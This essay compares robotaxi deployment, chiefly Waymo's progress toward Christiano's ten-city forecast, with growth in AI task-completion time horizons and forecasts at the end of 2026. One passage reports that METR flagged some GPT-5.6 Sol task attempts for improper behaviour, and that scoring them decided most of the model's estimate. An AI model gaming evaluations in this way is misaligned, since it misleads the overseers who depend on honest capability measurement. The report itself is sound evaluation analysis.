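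Driving and software also differ in what counts as a long task. METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a thousand one-hour math problems in a row are not a thousand-hour task, because anyone could split them up. A long drive is closer to a series of short problems than to one long one. The length of Tesla's horizon therefore means something different from the length of a software horizon, though one can still compare their growth rates.

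The most serious problem is that driving was the only domain in the study with data from real use. The others were benchmarks, which METR expected to be easier than real work, partly because tasks that are easy to run and score are also easy to train on. Some of the difference between 20 months and four may therefore come from comparing real driving with benchmarks.

### Software horizons in 2026

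AI time horizons on software tasks have kept growing. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR's estimates rose from about four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) cut its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. At that rate, adding another nine of reliability would take less than ten months.

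Some forecasters who expected fast progress still underestimated it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, wrote that in January she had predicted the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March, she thought that forecast was much too conservative. She also warned against taking the 12-hour estimate literally. Its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the task set contained few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

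METR now warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it used this spring. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate depended mostly on how METR scored attempts it had flagged for improper behaviour, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. Counting them as failures gave 11.3 hours, leaving them out gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR regarded none of these estimates as robust.

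The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, though the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But equal growth in horizons may not mean equal growth in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found, across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, that difficulty for AI hardly changes between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

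In this flat stretch, breaking work into shorter tasks won't make AI much more reliable if a two-minute task is nearly as hard as a 30-minute one. METR publishes horizons at 50% and 80% success but not at 99%, which it says would require many more tasks, most of them very short. It expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend. Even a perfect score on 228 independent tasks would not establish 99% reliability with 95% confidence, because that takes about 300 tasks without a failure.

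AI models appear less capable in real work than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reported on coding agents used in the company's own research. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, the agents completed 46% of tasks that take two to four hours and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). The 46% rate suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours, well below what the best models reach on METR's tests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from the staff of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard for an employee.

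In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compares extrapolations of METR's trend with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. For the start of September, the extrapolated horizon at 80% success was 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies real-world horizons of about 12 minutes and nine minutes. The 26.7 hours was inferred from another capability index, not measured in METR's own tests. Flawed tasks could also explain part of the gap. If a fifth of the tasks that researchers hand to agents are impossible or badly specified, no agent can exceed 80%, however good it is. Even so, a gap of more than a hundredfold is a strong reason not to infer reliability in an office from a benchmark.

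METR itself has begun to test messier work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented new evaluations that include longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that when models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff judged none of them useful. Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and he welcomed the change of method.

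### Which jobs are like driving

These failures have a different cause from the ones that delayed self-driving cars. A poorly designed evaluation hurts nobody, and the researcher can throw it away. Models may be weak at such work because developers have no quick, automatic way to score it and so can't easily train on it. Driving provides plenty of feedback, but its worst mistakes are rare and can't be undone. A forecaster who expects AI to be slow to become good at choosing research directions needs a separate argument, because the robotaxi delay doesn't support that forecast.

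The analogy to self-driving cars is closer when a mistake takes effect before anyone can check it. Pan and colleagues cite an Air Canada chatbot that gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. Like a driving mistake, this error took effect immediately. They also cite a report by Deloitte Australia for the government that contained a fabricated court quotation. Deloitte had time to check the report but still sent it out with errors, so having time to check improves reliability only if someone uses it.

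Using a second AI system as the checker helps less than you would expect from multiplying the two systems' failure rates. Pan and colleagues warn that copies of the same model tend to fail on the same cases.

A system that can tell when it is uncertain can become reliable more easily, by stopping to ask a person. Robotaxis do this when they call remote staff, but a car first has to find somewhere safe to stop, while most software can just wait. An agent that drafts code overnight for a programmer to review in the morning has little in common with a robotaxi. If a company lets the same agent change a live payment system on its own, the agent faces most of the same problems as the car, including rare failures that no practical amount of testing would have revealed.

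Many jobs contain both kinds of work, and an employer still needs the person until AI can do the harder kind. METR made this point about AI research, where the date of automation will probably depend on the last skills that AI acquires. Even if doubling is fast on most of a job's tasks, a 20-month doubling time on a single essential task could delay full automation by years.

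## The tenth city arrives in 2026, and AI has moved faster elsewhere

A commenter on Christiano's 2023 post asked him whether he would make the same bet again, at even odds, for July 2028. He said yes. His median forecast was 2.5 years until the public could hail self-driving cars in ten of the 50 largest US cities, or 3.5 years if the service also had to cover more than half of the commutes in each city. He had first written 2 and 2.5 years, then changed both within a minute of posting, and he told readers to take that as a sign of how stable the forecasts were. The revised medians fall in late January 2026 and late January 2027.

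### When did the tenth city qualify?

On 24 February 2026, Waymo took its first public riders in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando. According to Waymo's *Ready to Ride*, this brought its total to ten metro areas, the other six being Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Miami, Atlanta and Austin. Christiano's median date had passed four weeks earlier. But riders in the four new cities needed an invitation, and someone on a waiting list can't hail a car. Christiano seems to have read his condition the same way. In a 2026 comment, he noted that Waymo listed 11 cities, but he did not call the forecast fulfilled, because he thought a few still had waiting lists.

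The eleventh city was Nashville, where service began on 7 April, as Panzer (2026) reported in *Waymo Starts Autonomous Ride-Hailing Service in Nashville*. Waymo opened to everyone in Miami and Orlando that month, according to its *Florida's New Way to Ride* (2026). *Waymo expands driverless ride-hailing to all Orlando riders* (2026), from WKMG, dates the Orlando opening to 15 April. Waymo dropped its Nashville waiting list on 25 June, according to *From the road* (2026), its series of short posts. It opened Dallas to everyone on 4 August and Houston on 20 August. On 14 October, it opened San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa.

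The answer also depends on what counts as a city. Orlando is the country's 21st largest metro area, but the city itself has about 334,000 people and ranks 58th. Christiano wrote that all 11 cities were among the 50 largest, which is true only if they are ranked by metro area. The table counts one city per metro area.

| Ten of what | Waiting lists allowed? | Date reached | Delay after median date |
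|---|---|---|---|
| Metro areas | Yes | 24 February 2026 | 4 weeks |
| 50 largest cities | Yes | 7 April 2026 | 10 weeks |
| Metro areas | No | 20 August 2026 | 7 months |
| 50 largest cities | No | 14 October 2026 | 8½ months |
| 50 largest cities, with over half of commutes covered | No | Not yet (5 December 2026) | Median date is late January 2027 |

San Jose, the 13th largest city, lies within Waymo's Bay Area service. Counting it separately from San Francisco gives ten large cities without waiting lists on 20 August. A stricter reader might exclude Austin and Atlanta, where passengers can summon a Waymo only through Uber's app (Liedtke, 2026, *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets*). Excluding them still leaves exactly ten on 14 October.

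Journalists have had trouble with the count too. Waymo began service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa on 1 September, bringing its total to 14 metro areas, the number given in Holt's *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public* (2026). The same day, Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, wrote of 13 metro areas, apparently a slip, since the table below lists 14. Herger (2026), in *Waymo is now live in Tampa, San Diego, and Denver*, counted 15 fleets, probably including San Jose. Holt's phrase "open to the public" somewhat overstated the access, since Waymo was letting people in gradually from a list of tens of thousands, according to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*.

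The forecast of 2.5 years was good by any of these counts, since even the slowest gives 3.2 years. Christiano would have won the July 2028 bet nearly two years early. With the spread assumed for the 2016 forecasts, a median of 2.5 years gives about an 84% chance of ten cities within five years, and he was willing to bet on that at even odds.

The 3.5-year forecast will probably miss. If a service runs on 95% of days, about 53% of commute endpoints must lie inside its area for a city to pass. Nobody has published those percentages for each city, but Herger's table of service areas gives a rough idea. In September, Waymo covered about 50 of Houston's 640 square miles, 60 of Nashville's 476 and 50 of Dallas's 340. San Antonio, San Diego and Los Angeles had coverage equal to about an eighth to a quarter of their land. Jobs cluster downtown, so a small area can include many commutes. But even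 if all the other large cities passed, including Denver, three of these six would also have to pass in less than two months for the forecast to come true.

In his 2026 comment, Christiano was slightly too optimistic about both dates. He expected the first bar to be met a little before July 2026 and the second a little before January 2027. He also wrote that deployment had been faster than most technical people expected in 2016, but "somewhere around my 20th percentile", by which he appears to mean the slow end of his range. That reading fits the arithmetic, because a 60% chance of ten cities within seven years, with the same assumed spread, leaves about a 20% chance of waiting more than ten and a half years.

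His claim about other people is harder to check. On the same assumptions, someone who gave ten cities by 2023 a 40% chance had a median of about eight years, so 2026 was later than they expected too. The tenth city came sooner than expected only for people who had put the chance below about 30%. Christiano may well have met mostly such people, but his bets didn't record their probabilities.

### How much driving robotaxis do

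In September 2026, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California, or about 357,000 a week. These figures, from the state's Public Utilities Commission, are analysed in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). September's total was 50% higher than a year earlier, but the third-quarter total was 3% below the second quarter's. Waymo stayed off freeways for more than two months, until the end of July, which may explain much of the dip.

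The cars drove 18% more miles that quarter while carrying fewer passengers. They had no rider aboard for 47.9% of their miles, up from 41.1%. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo may have been positioning cars for new territory.

Waymo's target is a million rides a week nationwide by the end of 2026. If California accounts for between half and two thirds of the service, the national total is roughly 535,000 to 715,000 rides a week, well short of the target. California has about 2,100 of Waymo's cars, out of at least 3,800, and El Español's figure of 50 million driverless miles a quarter, in *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026), also suggests a share in that range. Herger's estimate of about four million rides a month would nearly meet the target, but it assumes 1.4 million monthly rides in the Bay Area alone, which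 is more than the regulator's total for all of California in July or August.

Waymo's fifty million miles a quarter come to 200 million a year. Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, so Waymo drives less than one in every 15,000 of them. The service is far more noticeable in San Francisco, where Christiano guessed that it had about a quarter of the ride-hailing market.

Waymo's rivals don't change the result. In February, Tesla and Amazon's Zoox were still testing in only a few US cities. By October, Tesla's robotaxi area in Houston was about 250 square miles, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026). That is several times Waymo's area there in September, but area is a poor guide to how many cars are available. Companies also run robotaxis in Chinese cities, which Christiano's bets excluded.

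The most favourable safety figures come from Waymo itself. Over 127 million miles, the company reported that, compared with human drivers, it had a tenfold reduction in crashes causing serious injury or worse and a twelvefold reduction in crashes that injured pedestrians. In June it put the reduction in serious and fatal crashes at 94%. In the regulator's data, Waymo's collisions in California fell to 201 in the third quarter, from 291, and the rate of 6.0 per million miles was the lowest in seven quarters. These counts include any contact, however minor, so they can't be compared directly with police records of human crashes.

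None of this establishes the risk of death. Waymo had driven over 200 million miles by February, so it has probably passed the 275 million in RAND's test by now, but the test also requires that those miles include no deaths and be driven by a single version of the software.

### Why they don't spread faster

The last obstacle to Waymo's launch in San Diego seems to have been a permit. California's regulator approved the expansion in mid-August, and *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch* (Aere, 2026) described the company as ready to start. Waymo took its first public riders there about two weeks later. A forecaster who judged the technology by the number of cities Waymo served would have missed that its cars could already drive in San Diego.

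Waymo also needs more cars. Its fleet has nearly doubled since August 2025, to 3,800 vehicles, but in 2018 it had agreed to buy up to 82,000, about twenty times as many. Only about 300 of its vehicles were Ojais, its next-generation van, when it opened the model to all riders in Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, according to AutoTechInsight's *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets* (2026).

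Money is less of a constraint than it was in 2023, when an engineer blamed it for the slow expansion. Waymo has since raised $16 billion, partly to pay for more cars, and is preparing for service in more than 20 cities. This shows that investors expect profits, though the taxis drive nearly half their miles empty and fares from the rest have to cover the full cost. Public resistance has not stopped the expansion either. People were disabling cars with traffic cones in 2023, but by 2026 Californians were taking more than 50,000 rides a day.

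Some limits are still technical. Waymo's remote staff helped its cars 161,824 times in California in the third quarter, or about once every 206 miles, and the rate per mile was no better than in the second quarter. Many of these stops may be trivial, but they mean the company has to employ more people as its cars drive further. Freeways are another limit. Waymo had not yet begun driverless tests on Dallas's freeways when it opened its service there to everyone in August.

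Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, about four and a half years after Christiano's first bet. It took almost six more years to reach ten cities without waiting lists. That second period involved technical work as well as deployment, because the software had to handle new cities and faster roads. Still, anyone who treated the first working service as the end of the problem would have been wrong by more years than someone who only misjudged when that service would start.

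### Driving compared with engineering and mathematics

Since Christiano compared driving with engineering and science in 2023, AI has advanced much faster in those fields than on the road. Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026 (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...*, October 2026). In November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that multiplying two very large *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*<sup>2.25</sup> arithmetic operations and no fewer (Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, November 2026). Decades of earlier work had lowered the exponent only to about 2.37.

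AI has also improved quickly at ordinary paid work. In *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

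These results fit Christiano's view much better than the view that AI should master driving many years before engineering, but they don't show that driving is harder. Waymo's cars were carrying the public without a driver in 2020, when no AI could write a substantial program, and people still supervise most of the code that AI writes today. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute. AI worked alone in driving first, but it now does a far larger share of the world's software work than of its driving.

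Mathematics is an especially favourable case for AI because a system can fail at a proof a thousand times and succeed once, and mathematicians can then check the proof. A robotaxi has to succeed nearly every time. AI agents are still far from that reliability on the Remote Labor Index. Their success rate rose more than sixteenfold, but their failure rate fell only from 97.5% to 58.7%, well short of the tenfold cut needed for one nine of reliability. Such an agent may still be worth using, because a client can reject a bad design and ask for another.

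### Inconsistent answers and slow profits

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) measured the reliability gap directly. It has 544 questions that people find easy, built from questions that some AI model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When the models had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average fell to 86%. That is about the chance of getting five independent tries all right at 97% each. A company that runs the same step thousands of times would notice the problem, even though a user who asks one question hardly would.

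Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped far less with images than with text. These models can do research mathematics, so this is another example of Moravec's paradox. Models also lag in controlling movement. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026), general-purpose models controlled a simulated humanoid, and the best succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. So the slow progress of self-driving cars may be a reasonable guide to AI progress in physical work, even though it was a poor guide to progress in coding.

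Businesses have been slower to profit from AI than its abilities would suggest. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that only 37% of the companies surveyed reported any effect on operating profit. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). These figures support Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that organisations take a long time to adapt. But AI has still spread much further than robotaxis, which drive one mile in 15,000. A company can start using a new model the day it comes out, without buying vehicles or waiting for a city permit. The slow profits may reflect unreliable models or managers who haven't yet reorganised the work, and McKinsey's figure doesn't distinguish between the two.

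### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Christiano does not appear to have given a new figure for transformative AI by July 2033. His one-in-three estimate for superintelligence within a year makes his old 30% look out of date. He could still hold the 30% estimate only if he thought developers would probably slow down for years.

Other forecasters disagree widely. The AI Futures Project (November 2026), which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gives a 35% to 65% chance, depending on the author, that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The main evidence in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab. The researcher Ege Erdil is much more doubtful. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), he told Patel there was about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before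 2029, and gave a median of 2040 for full automation.

Part of this gap exists because the forecasts cover different events, since full automation requires AI to spread through the economy as well as become capable. That can't explain all of it, because Erdil gives a lower probability even for AI that surpasses human experts, and allows an extra year for it to happen.
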